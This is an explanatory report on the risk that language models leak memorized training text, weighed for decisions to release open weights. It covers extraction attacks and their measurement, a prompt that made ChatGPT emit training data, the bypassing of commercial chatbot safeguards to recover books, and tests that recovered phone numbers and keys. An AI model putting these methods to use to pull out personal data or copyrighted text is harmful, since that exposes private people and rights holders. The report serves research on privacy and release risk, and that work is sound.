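# Training data extraction risk in decisions to release open-weight AI models

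## What training data extraction is and what publishing weights changes

Training data extraction means getting an AI model to output pieces of the text it was trained on. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web, and a model retains some passages closely enough that a suitable prompt can recover them almost word for word. The recovered text may be a software licence that appears on thousands of websites, but it may also be a stranger's phone number or a page of a copyrighted novel.

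Researchers have extracted training data both from models that companies run on their own servers and from models that anyone may download, which are usually called open-weight models. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives a timeline of open-weight models from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, in August 2026. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so extraction is one of the few ways outsiders can find out what a model was trained on.

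### How text gets into a model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely next token. The program writes a paragraph by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again.

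The probabilities come out of the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node in a neural network influences the next. Training adjusts those numbers. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to make this quantity small:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the formula, w is the model's weights and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The formula does not distinguish between learning English and memorizing a particular web page. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solution to the task, taken literally, is to memorize what follows every prefix in the training set. Training sets are so large that models mostly learn general patterns instead, but they also memorize some passages.

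Developers build a model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Post-training uses smaller, curated datasets, human ratings and automatically checkable problems to teach the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and anyone who holds the weights can do it later. Each stage uses different data, so a finished chatbot may retain both web pages scraped for pre-training and examples that the company wrote or bought for post-training.

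A public chatbot is usually a model inside a larger system that filters its inputs and outputs. A company that publishes weights releases the model without the rest of that system.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and membership inference

*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a version of LLaMA on a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The prompt was the line about Tom and Daisy, who "smashed up things and creatures", cut off at the word "retreated", and the model sampled each new token from its 40 most likely. The probability that it would reproduce the book's continuation exactly was 0.1431, or about one in seven, which is too high to be explained by general competence in English. The model's single most likely continuation differed from the book's only in having an ellipsis where Fitzgerald has a full stop.

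Cooper and Grimmelmann call a piece of training data memorized when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Under that definition, LLaMA had memorized the passage by the end of training, before anyone prompted it. Extraction is intentionally getting the model to produce the copy, which the researchers then did. Cooper and Grimmelmann use regurgitation for any output of a near-exact copy, whatever the user wanted. The term is most useful when the user wasn't trying to get a copy, as when a student asks for help with an essay on the 1920s and unknowingly receives Fitzgerald's prose.

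Membership inference is weaker than extraction. It uses the model's behavior to guess whether a particular record was in the training data, and it recovers no text. The answer is unsurprising for a famous novel, but if the dataset came from a clinic, correctly inferring that someone's record was included discloses that they were a patient.

Resemblance alone doesn't count as any of these. Cooper and Grimmelmann show a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognizable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy.

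People dispute whether a model's weights contain a copy of the text it can reproduce, or whether each user makes the copy by prompting. If users make the copy, publishing the weights doesn't publish the text. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, if you measure it in the right units and decode the result. The *Gatsby* figure is evidence against this view. A toothpick yields any text equally well because the reader supplies the text in the decoding, whereas training has led the model to assign Fitzgerald's words a higher probability than nearly every other continuation of the same length. Whether the law treats the weights as a copy is a separate question, and courts have their own tests for it.

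### The GPT-2 attack

Carlini and colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Apple and several universities, made extraction a practical concern with an experiment they posted in December 2020 and published at a security conference in 2021. They targeted GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose it partly for ethical reasons, because the model and the pages were already public.

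A language model can memorize a few passages even if its average loss on training text is close to its loss on unseen text, because those passages barely change the average. GPT-2's loss on training text was only about 10 percent below its loss on unseen text. Most researchers expected extraction attacks to fail because they associated memorization with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text.

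Carlini and colleagues sampled 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, some from an empty prompt and others from a few words of web text. As the next step in extraction, they used membership inference to guess which passages came from the training set. GPT-2's confidence alone was a poor guide because the model also assigned high probability to empty repetition ("I love you. I love you"). They therefore compared its predictions with those of a smaller version of GPT-2, or with how well zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, compressed the passage. If a passage compresses poorly but GPT-2 predicts it easily, the model has probably memorized it.

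The researchers selected 1,800 candidate passages, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI check them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorized. With the best combination of prompts and ranking, 67 percent of candidates were memorized. Forty-six of the passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document. The researchers also found that GPT-2 could reproduce text that had since been removed from its original web page.

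*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the verified amount of extracted text at about 0.00001 percent of the training set. The original team called its count an extremely loose lower bound, having inspected only 1,800 samples. One of its side experiments also suggests that a poor prompt can miss text the model has memorized. GPT-2 continued pi correctly for 25 digits when given "3.14159" and for 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159".

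Nasr and colleagues used existing techniques to extract gigabytes of training text from downloadable models such as Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon. Those techniques worked poorly on ChatGPT, whose post-training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The researchers then devised a prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and output training data at 150 times its normal rate.

Attack methods improve after a model is released, but the published weights stay the same. A developer who tries and fails to extract training data the week before publication therefore can't conclude that later attacks will also fail.

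### Release options and what the developer keeps

Publishing weights changes what anyone can do about the risk of extraction, but it doesn't create that risk, since extraction also works against a query service, as the ChatGPT result shows. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and most later accounts follow that scheme. Five options matter for extraction.

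| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Query service | Answers from the provider's servers, sometimes also fine-tuning there | Filters, rate limits, logs and accounts; the power to retrain, replace or shut down the model |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights, after approval | Who gets a copy from the developer, and on what terms; very little about what recipients do or pass on |
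| Staged release | Query access or a smaller model first, more later | Everything not yet published, including the decision to stop |
| Open weights | A copy for anyone | Future versions and the developer's own hosted copy |

A provider that offers a model only through a query service can make extraction harder. The attack on GPT-2 took 600,000 samples. A provider can log or limit that kind of traffic, close the account behind it, and use a filter to block known training text. Cooper and colleagues note that a passage with a probability of 0.002 should turn up about once in 500 samples. A strict rate limit gives such a passage some protection. Once the weights are published, an attacker can generate 500 samples quickly on their own machine, where the provider can't monitor or limit them.

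Opinions differ on whether gated download is a good compromise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, lists controlled download among the options that preserve many benefits of openness without the full risk. Solaiman considers gating technically unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer can't monitor this, but grants that it is still a barrier. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, say many developers prefer hosted services because released models are hard to control. For extraction, Solaiman's doubt seems more important. Gating reduces the number of people who try to extract data but doesn't limit the methods they can try, and a single leaked copy makes the weights openly available.

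One form of staged release is to publish smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, says the company staged it because of concern about misuse of the larger versions. It also describes research done between stages on bias, misuse and the detection of generated text. The extraction attack on GPT-2 came about a year after the last stage, too late to affect any of these release decisions.

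Staged release now more commonly starts with a query service. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a sequence in which the developer first gives partners or the public access through its own servers, may then do more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that little systemic risk remains. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI roughly followed this sequence with GLM-5.3, starting with vetted security partners, then widening access, and finally releasing the full weights. This method depends on keeping the weights private during the early stages. Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

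Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, and that none of these options exist for open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the same loss of control and looks for other chokepoints where governments could act. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. If a woman discovers two years after release that a model recites her old address, the next version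 can leave it out, but every existing copy of the old one will still contain it.

### What can come out, and whom it hurts

The first researchers to study extraction worried about personal data. Extracting a single correct record can harm someone who had no part in training the model and no say in its release. This is true even if the data isn't secret. Carlini and colleagues borrow the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that moving information out of the setting its owner intended violates privacy. They extracted the full contact details of a person who had posted them online for a software project, not for a chatbot to give out. Extraction from a model trained on private messages would be worse, since it would expose information that was meant to stay private.

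Proprietary text in training data belongs either to outside owners, such as authors and newspapers, or to the developer. Developers copied the outside owners' works from the web or from books, and a stray extracted sentence matters much less to these owners than a long passage that could replace the original. The developer's own text is mainly post-training data, which may have cost a great deal and which competitors would like to have. Because the developer would bear the loss if this data were extracted and also decides whether to publish the weights, it has strong reason to weigh that risk properly. It has much less reason to weigh the risk to private individuals whose personal details, such as an old address, appear in the training data.

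Hazardous knowledge, such as methods for making biological weapons, doesn't fit the definition of extraction well, because a paraphrase of a working procedure is as dangerous as a quotation. The harm also falls on the public at large. Developers have therefore concentrated on what a model can help a person do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for hazardous biosecurity content when it built gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model the way an attacker might. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that even this altered model fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. The test did not measure how much memorized personal data, such as phone numbers,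 the model can recite.

The usual standard for deciding whether to publish a model's weights is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. By this standard, one memorized passage that exists nowhere else could matter more than a large amount of memorized licences and scripture that anyone can find with a search engine. To apply the standard to extraction, the developer has to estimate what the weights contain that people can't easily get elsewhere and how easily it can be extracted. The developer has to do this before release and account for attacks that may not exist yet.

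## How extraction is measured and what possession of the weights adds

### The standard test

Developers who publish a figure for memorization mostly get it from one simple test. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data and prompts the model with the first half, the prefix. The model then generates 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding). The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match the real second half, the target suffix. The tester repeats this for thousands of passages, and the share extracted is the model's extraction rate.

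The test takes little compute, and greedy decoding gives the same output every time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that such rates appear routinely in the technical reports for new models, including Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

To see how long a coincidental match could be, Nasr and colleagues compared news articles with a large training dataset compiled before the articles were written. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled that figure to 50 tokens, which is about 38 words.

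Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was just good guessing. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

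The same researchers show that a test can mislead if it isn't also run on text the model never saw in training. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model output a chosen sentence, and treated success as proof of memorization. On Llama 2 13B, it found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have.

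### Extraction probability and the number of tries

The standard test can also miss text that a model would readily produce. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, one of a family of research models with public training data. For 36 tokens of the suffix, the correct token was the most likely one. The next correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding diverged from the original text and never returned to it, and the standard test recorded no extraction. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens instead, it reproduced the whole suffix 16.2 percent of the time.

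Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring that percentage, the extraction probability, directly. It is the probability of the suffix's first token given the prefix, multiplied by the probability of its second token given everything before it, and so on to the end:

$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i \mid r, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here p is the extraction probability, r is the prefix, and s₁ to sₖ are the tokens of the suffix. This probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

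Because token probabilities multiply, even a confident model seldom reproduces a long text exactly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a model that assigns every correct token a 90 percent chance. Its chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, and its chance of reproducing 100 tokens is below 0.003 percent.

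Against that background, the scores for the *Great Gatsby* sentence about Tom and Daisy are very high. LLaMA 1 30B gave Fitzgerald's exact wording a probability of 0.352, which requires an average of nearly 98 percent per token. Both LLaMA 1 30B and Microsoft's Phi 4 have memorized the sentence, but extracting it by sampling would take about 3 tries on average with LLaMA and over 62 with Phi 4, about twenty times as many.

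The average number of tries is 1/p. An attacker may care more about the chance of succeeding within a fixed budget. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a particular phone number. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the number, and would need about 3 million queries for a 95 percent chance.

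| Extraction probability | Example | Average tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | *Gatsby* sentence, LLaMA 1 30B | 3 | 7 |
| 0.162 | Hayes and colleagues' passage, Pythia 12B | 6 | 17 |
| 0.016 | *Gatsby* sentence, Phi 4 | over 62 | over 180 |
| 0.001 | A common cutoff for counting text as extracted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | The phone number above | 1 million | 3 million |

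The formula also applies to models that can fill in tokens in orders other than left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it for such models by multiplying the token probabilities in the order in which the model recovers the tokens.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two measurements on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. On the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, the standard greedy test extracted 1.3 percent of the emails, while unlimited sampling would extract 9.04 percent. On the 12-billion-weight version, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The choice of measurement can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher rate on the greedy test than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another research model, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every number of tries.

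The standard greedy extraction rate can be too high for a user who draws only a few samples. On Pythia 2.8B, a user needed more than 17 tries per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of extraction matched the greedy rate.

Chance can't explain most of the text that Hayes and colleagues extracted, though with a very large number of tries a model can output some text it hasn't memorized. They tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that wasn't part of Pythia's training data. With 500,000 tries for each email, 0.3 percent of these unseen emails had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails.

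A model can also memorize text that nobody could realistically sample. *First Principles* tested how high a probability unseen prose can reach by pairing books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same writers. With quotations from older works removed, no passage in the later books scored above 10⁻²¹. Sampling a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. By the cutoff for the pair that includes *The Da Vinci Code*, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of that book, but only 12.3 percent was extractable within 100,000 tries. The 12.3 percent is the better guide to what an attacker can sample today, but the 68.5 percent matters for published weights because a better search method could later extract some of the rest.

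### Scoring a known text and searching for an unknown one

A tester can calculate an extraction probability without sampling by running the whole passage, prefix and suffix together, through the model once and reading off the probability the model assigned to each actual token. A probability of one in a billion therefore takes no more computation to measure than one in two. But the tester must already have the exact text.

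Scoring candidate text works well for auditors who already have the text they want to check, such as a developer with its own training data or a novelist with a manuscript. It can also help someone confirm a guess. A stalker who has narrowed a woman's address down to ten possibilities can score all ten and see whether one stands out. It is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what the model contains, because they have to generate a lot of text and work out which parts came from the training data.

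In 2023, Nasr and colleagues released the first large-scale measurement of blind searching. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens of output, and looked for 50-token sequences that also appeared in the model's training data. They recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct sequences from each of nine models with public training data. For models with undisclosed training data, they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text instead, a method that can miss memorized text but rarely produces a false match.

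Researchers compared blind searching with the standard test on the six-billion-weight GPT-Neo. After several hundred billion tokens of output, the blind search had found only 35 percent of the passages that the standard test identified as memorized, along with some that the test missed. So a blind attacker finds less than an auditor who has the training data, but the auditor's list doesn't include everything an attacker can extract.

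The length of the search also mattered. Pythia 1.4B at first appeared to leak more than the larger GPT-Neo, but with further sampling it began to yield fewer new sequences, while GPT-Neo went on to yield more than 30 million. A short test before release could have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test rejects a reproduced page of a novel if one comma is wrong, though a reader or copyright owner would hardly care. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as near-verbatim if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the original. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the combined probability of all such outputs.

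A passage has too many near-verbatim variants to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples.

The researchers use a form of beam search instead. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with every next token the sampling settings allow, and keeps the best 20 results. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The method works because a memorized passage and its close variants stay near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped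 some close copies.

For the *Gatsby* sentence on LLaMA 1 13B, counting near-verbatim copies raises the extraction probability from 0.1431 to at least 0.716. The standard test extracted 0.61 percent of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Measuring exact extraction probability raised the rate to 1.42 percent, and also counting near-verbatim copies raised it to 2.57 percent. All the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model's training, so coincidence alone doesn't explain the higher rates.

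Larger models had more of these hidden copies. For *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim measurement added 76 passages on the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 on the largest. Most of those 1,606 could not have appeared exactly under the sampling settings. The differences were often as small as a space after a dash, and the researchers suggest that training on several editions of the book may be one cause.

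The increase matters more for prose than for numbers, because a paragraph with five altered tokens can still replace the original for most purposes, but a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person.

### Which texts a model memorizes

Testing a finished model shows what it has memorized but seldom shows why. A sentence may be easy to extract because the training data repeated it or because it was already predictable. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by training their own models. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into a large English corpus, and chose at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. They trained models with one or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, each alongside a comparison model trained without the insertions.

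More copies led to more memorization, but the effect of a given number of copies was weaker in a larger corpus. When the researchers inserted the same texts the same number of times, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized them less well on nearly every test than the model trained on 100 billion. A password that appears once is therefore at greater risk in a small corpus than in a large one. This may partly explain why GPT-2, trained on only 40 gigabytes of text, could reproduce usernames from a single document.

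Model size had the opposite effect: the eight-billion-weight models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the one-billion-weight models. Developers have been increasing both model size and corpus size, and *Hubble* can't show which effect is stronger in the largest models because its biggest corpus had only 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

The timing of insertion also mattered. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, they detected no memorization of them in the final model. Texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. Developers use post-training data even later, but these experiments covered only pre-training.

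Attacks on the invented biographies were more accurate when the attacker already knew more about the person. When the researchers supplied the other details in a biography and asked for the missing one, attacks on the eight-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus were close to 100 percent accurate after just 16 copies. Accuracy fell considerably when they supplied only the name. Models also memorized some kinds of detail, such as email addresses and occupations, differently from others, so an attacker could extract one fact from a document but not the next.

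The result again depended on the method of measurement. For Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, the model's probabilities showed clear signs of memorization, but tests for exact reproduction began to detect it only at 16 copies. A developer who tests only for exact reproduction may therefore miss memorization that the probabilities would reveal.

### What someone with the weights can do

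People with the weights can take as many samples as their hardware allows. Query services limit the number of requests, but the limits are often too high to matter. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) reports that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 3,500 queries a minute to GPT-3.5 and 500 to GPT-4. At 3,500 a minute, the 3 million samples for the one-in-a-million phone number would take about 14 hours. If each sample were 50 tokens long, they would cost about $300 at the price Nasr and colleagues quoted for one GPT-3.5 model, $0.002 per thousand tokens.

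With open weights, no provider sees the queries or can close the account sending them, and this is probably the more important difference. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could set its rate limit below the number of tries an extraction takes, which is impossible once the weights are public.

Someone with the weights also gets the exact probability of every token. Some services return probabilities too, but typically for only the 20 most likely tokens. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) shows how an attacker can use token probabilities to recover text without already having all of it. Its method, membership decoding, compares the target model with a reference model at each step. It favors a token if the target model assigns it a much higher probability than the reference model does, because that difference suggests that the target model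 was trained on that token. This can select the correct token where greedy decoding would choose a wrong one.

Membership decoding recovered some 10-token suffixes in which greedy decoding got one or two tokens wrong. Chen and Shokri say that about 90 percent of training sequences are only partially memorized and so fall outside the standard test. That figure overstates the danger, because their definition counts a sequence as partially memorized whether the model misses one token out of ten or nine. The attacker also needs a real prefix, for example from a document with the sensitive part blacked out. But an identity number fits in 10 tokens, so even a short recovery could do harm.

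Chat services place the user's text inside a conversation. Nasr and colleagues point out that the model then replies to the text instead of continuing it, which defeats the standard extraction test. With the weights, a tester can leave out the conversation format, supply plain text and choose the decoding method. Many developers also publish the base model, which has had no chat training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced text from books, while the chat version hardly did.

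Developers often release a model in several sizes or versions, and some research groups also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. These models and checkpoints don't all memorize the same passages. In tests on Pythia with 100,000 training sequences, More and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if any of their attacks recovered it. Using several checkpoints raised the extraction rate by up to 1.5 times. Changing the prompt recovered over 20 percent more, and sometimes a shorter prompt worked where a longer one had failed. Combining the attacks roughly doubled the rate.

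A developer who tests only the final checkpoint with one prompt will underestimate how much training data can be extracted from the whole release. Query services can also expose several versions, but the provider can withdraw the old ones.

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can restore verbatim recall that safety training had suppressed, both in an open-weight model and in closed models whose providers offer fine-tuning as a service. A provider can screen or stop fine-tuning on its own service, but not on copies of the weights that other people hold.

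### How much closed models leak

Training data can also be extracted from closed models, so having the weights matters less than it otherwise would. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They had no token probabilities and little control over decoding, and they couldn't run the standard test, but they still recovered long passages from all four models. These included nearly all of a few books, though most of their experiments yielded 10 percent of a book or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced book text on request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

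The evidence for memorization is strong even though the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. The only text from the books they gave the models was a short opening snippet, and they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, so they probably missed some shorter memorized passages. For each model, they chose the settings that recovered the most text, but they don't claim to have reached the maximum. Because the settings differed, the results can't be used to rank the four models. They also don't show how much text someone with the weights could extract.

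Closed access therefore protects less than it may appear to, but the provider can still act after learning of an attack. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. When the waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

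Closed access also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a model has memorized. With an open-weight model, a novelist can have every page of a book scored for how likely the model is to generate it, including passages that would almost never appear in an ordinary sample. With a closed model that doesn't provide token probabilities, the novelist can only prompt it and read the output, and a refusal doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the text. Publishing the weights gives novelists and attackers the same measuring tools.

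The amount of risk that publication adds depends on the text. If several commercial models already reproduce a famous novel, an open-weight model that also reproduces it adds little risk. If a customer's address appears only in one developer's training data, the relevant alternative to publishing the weights is offering the model only through that developer's query service. An attacker using the service would have to get past the filters and risk losing the account, and the developer could replace the model once someone reported the leak.

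## What personal data can be recovered from released models

Researchers have to check a model's output against its training data to measure how much personal data it leaks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the few models whose developers published both the weights and the data. One is OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained on its own public dataset, Dolma.

### Two tests on OLMo

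Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, tested two versions of OLMo with seven billion weights each. They searched the code in Dolma for email addresses, US phone numbers and secret keys, which work like passwords for programs that connect to online services.

To measure accidental disclosure, the researchers gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics problems, such as converting units, and checked whether the answers contained any address, number or key from Dolma. To simulate an attacker with partial knowledge, they took code from Dolma, blanked out the sensitive item and asked the model to supply it, using six styles of prompt. Only the exact missing item counted as a success, so a different person's real phone number counted as a failure. The table shows how often a model disclosed something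 at least once in ten tries.

| Test | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-v1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| Attacker with partial knowledge, all items | about 1.9% | 2.41% |
| Email addresses, most effective prompt | 1.1% | 0.33% |
| Phone numbers, most effective prompt | 3.55% | 4.84% |
| Secret keys, most effective prompt | 0.95% | 3.54% |

For the newer version, Ai2 switched to a collection of code whose creators had filtered out many email addresses and keys. The number of code samples containing email addresses fell by 91 percent, and the number containing keys by 65 percent. But the dataset contained 69 percent more phone numbers, with only about 4 percent more code samples. Rabin and colleagues suspect that nobody had filtered for phone numbers.

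Accidental disclosure fell, but the simulated attacks succeeded more often. The extra phone numbers explain part of the increase. The increase for keys is harder to explain, because the newer dataset had far fewer of them. With the most effective prompt, the older model output 19 keys in about 2,000 attempts and the newer one output 21 in about 600. The filter may have removed mostly keys that the model wouldn't have memorized anyway, but with so few successes, the cause is uncertain.

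### Recall and guesswork

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found higher rates in ordinary documents. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* examines the Pythia models and their public training dataset, the Pile, which the researchers estimate contains 12.6 million email addresses. They checked 483 contact details and internet (IP) addresses by hand, then prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each one. Pythia 6.9B completed 13.6 percent of the items exactly, including nearly 20 percent of the email addresses, 14 percent of the IP addresses and under 5 percent of the phone numbers. Even the smallest model, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7 percent. Models got the area code right about five times as often as the whole phone number, and an area code can suggest where someone lives.

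Some of these successes may be guesses. If a prompt names Maria Lopez and her employer, a model might produce her work email address without ever having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this explanation on three multilingual models in 32 languages. For each item, they measured the longest run of characters it shared with the prompt, as a fraction of the item's length. When the largest model completed an email address correctly, the average overlap was 0.90, compared with 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18, and in many of the successful cases the prompt already contained a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. The models recovered almost nothing when the overlap was low.

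Luo and colleagues also gave the models only a person's name or a few other details, and the largest model produced the right email address in about 0.06 percent of attempts. Most of the addresses the models recovered this way were Gmail addresses built from the person's name, which an attacker could have guessed without a model.

This is a good reason to distrust the 13.6 percent figure, since Subramani and colleagues didn't control for overlap, but it doesn't show that models leak no personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model whose training data included the Enron emails. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header with blank sender, recipient and subject lines. On average, the output contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails. The model may have produced a few by combining common names with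 the company's domain, but the prompt contained no clue about any particular person. Luo and colleagues also tested only what outsiders can learn from a model's outputs, not attacks that use the weights.

*Hubble* also found that attackers do better when they already know more. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) notes that attackers who have the surrounding training text recover more personal data than those who know only a name. The person most able to extract someone's phone number from a model may therefore be someone with an old copy of the page where the number appeared.

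### Templates and rare records

Leybzon (2024), in *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, tested OLMo-7B on the openings of 1.2 million training documents. The model had memorized 26,423 of them, meaning it reproduced 32 tokens exactly. Leybzon used another language model to sort the passages by type. Contact information made up 1.59 percent of the memorized passages but only 0.48 percent of a random sample. Passages about named individuals were underrepresented, at 2.6 percent of the memorized passages and 10.6 percent of the sample.

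Templates probably explain much of the difference. Online directories publish thousands of pages that give a business's address and phone number in the same question-and-answer wording, with only the details changed. This wording appears so often in training data that a model can predict nearly all of it, which leaves only a few tokens specific to each business. Software that removes duplicate documents keeps these pages because no two are identical, and Ai2's filter for personal data also missed some of them.

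The threefold difference probably overstates how much contact information leaks. Some of the memorized templates only refer to a phone number and address further down the page, so a model can meet the test for memorization without reproducing either. When Leybzon repeated the experiment on Pythia, contact information made up 0.57 percent of memorized passages and 0.45 percent of the sample, a difference that could be due to chance. The Pythia passages came from random positions in the training data, whereas all the OLMo passages came from the start of documents, where templates may be more common.

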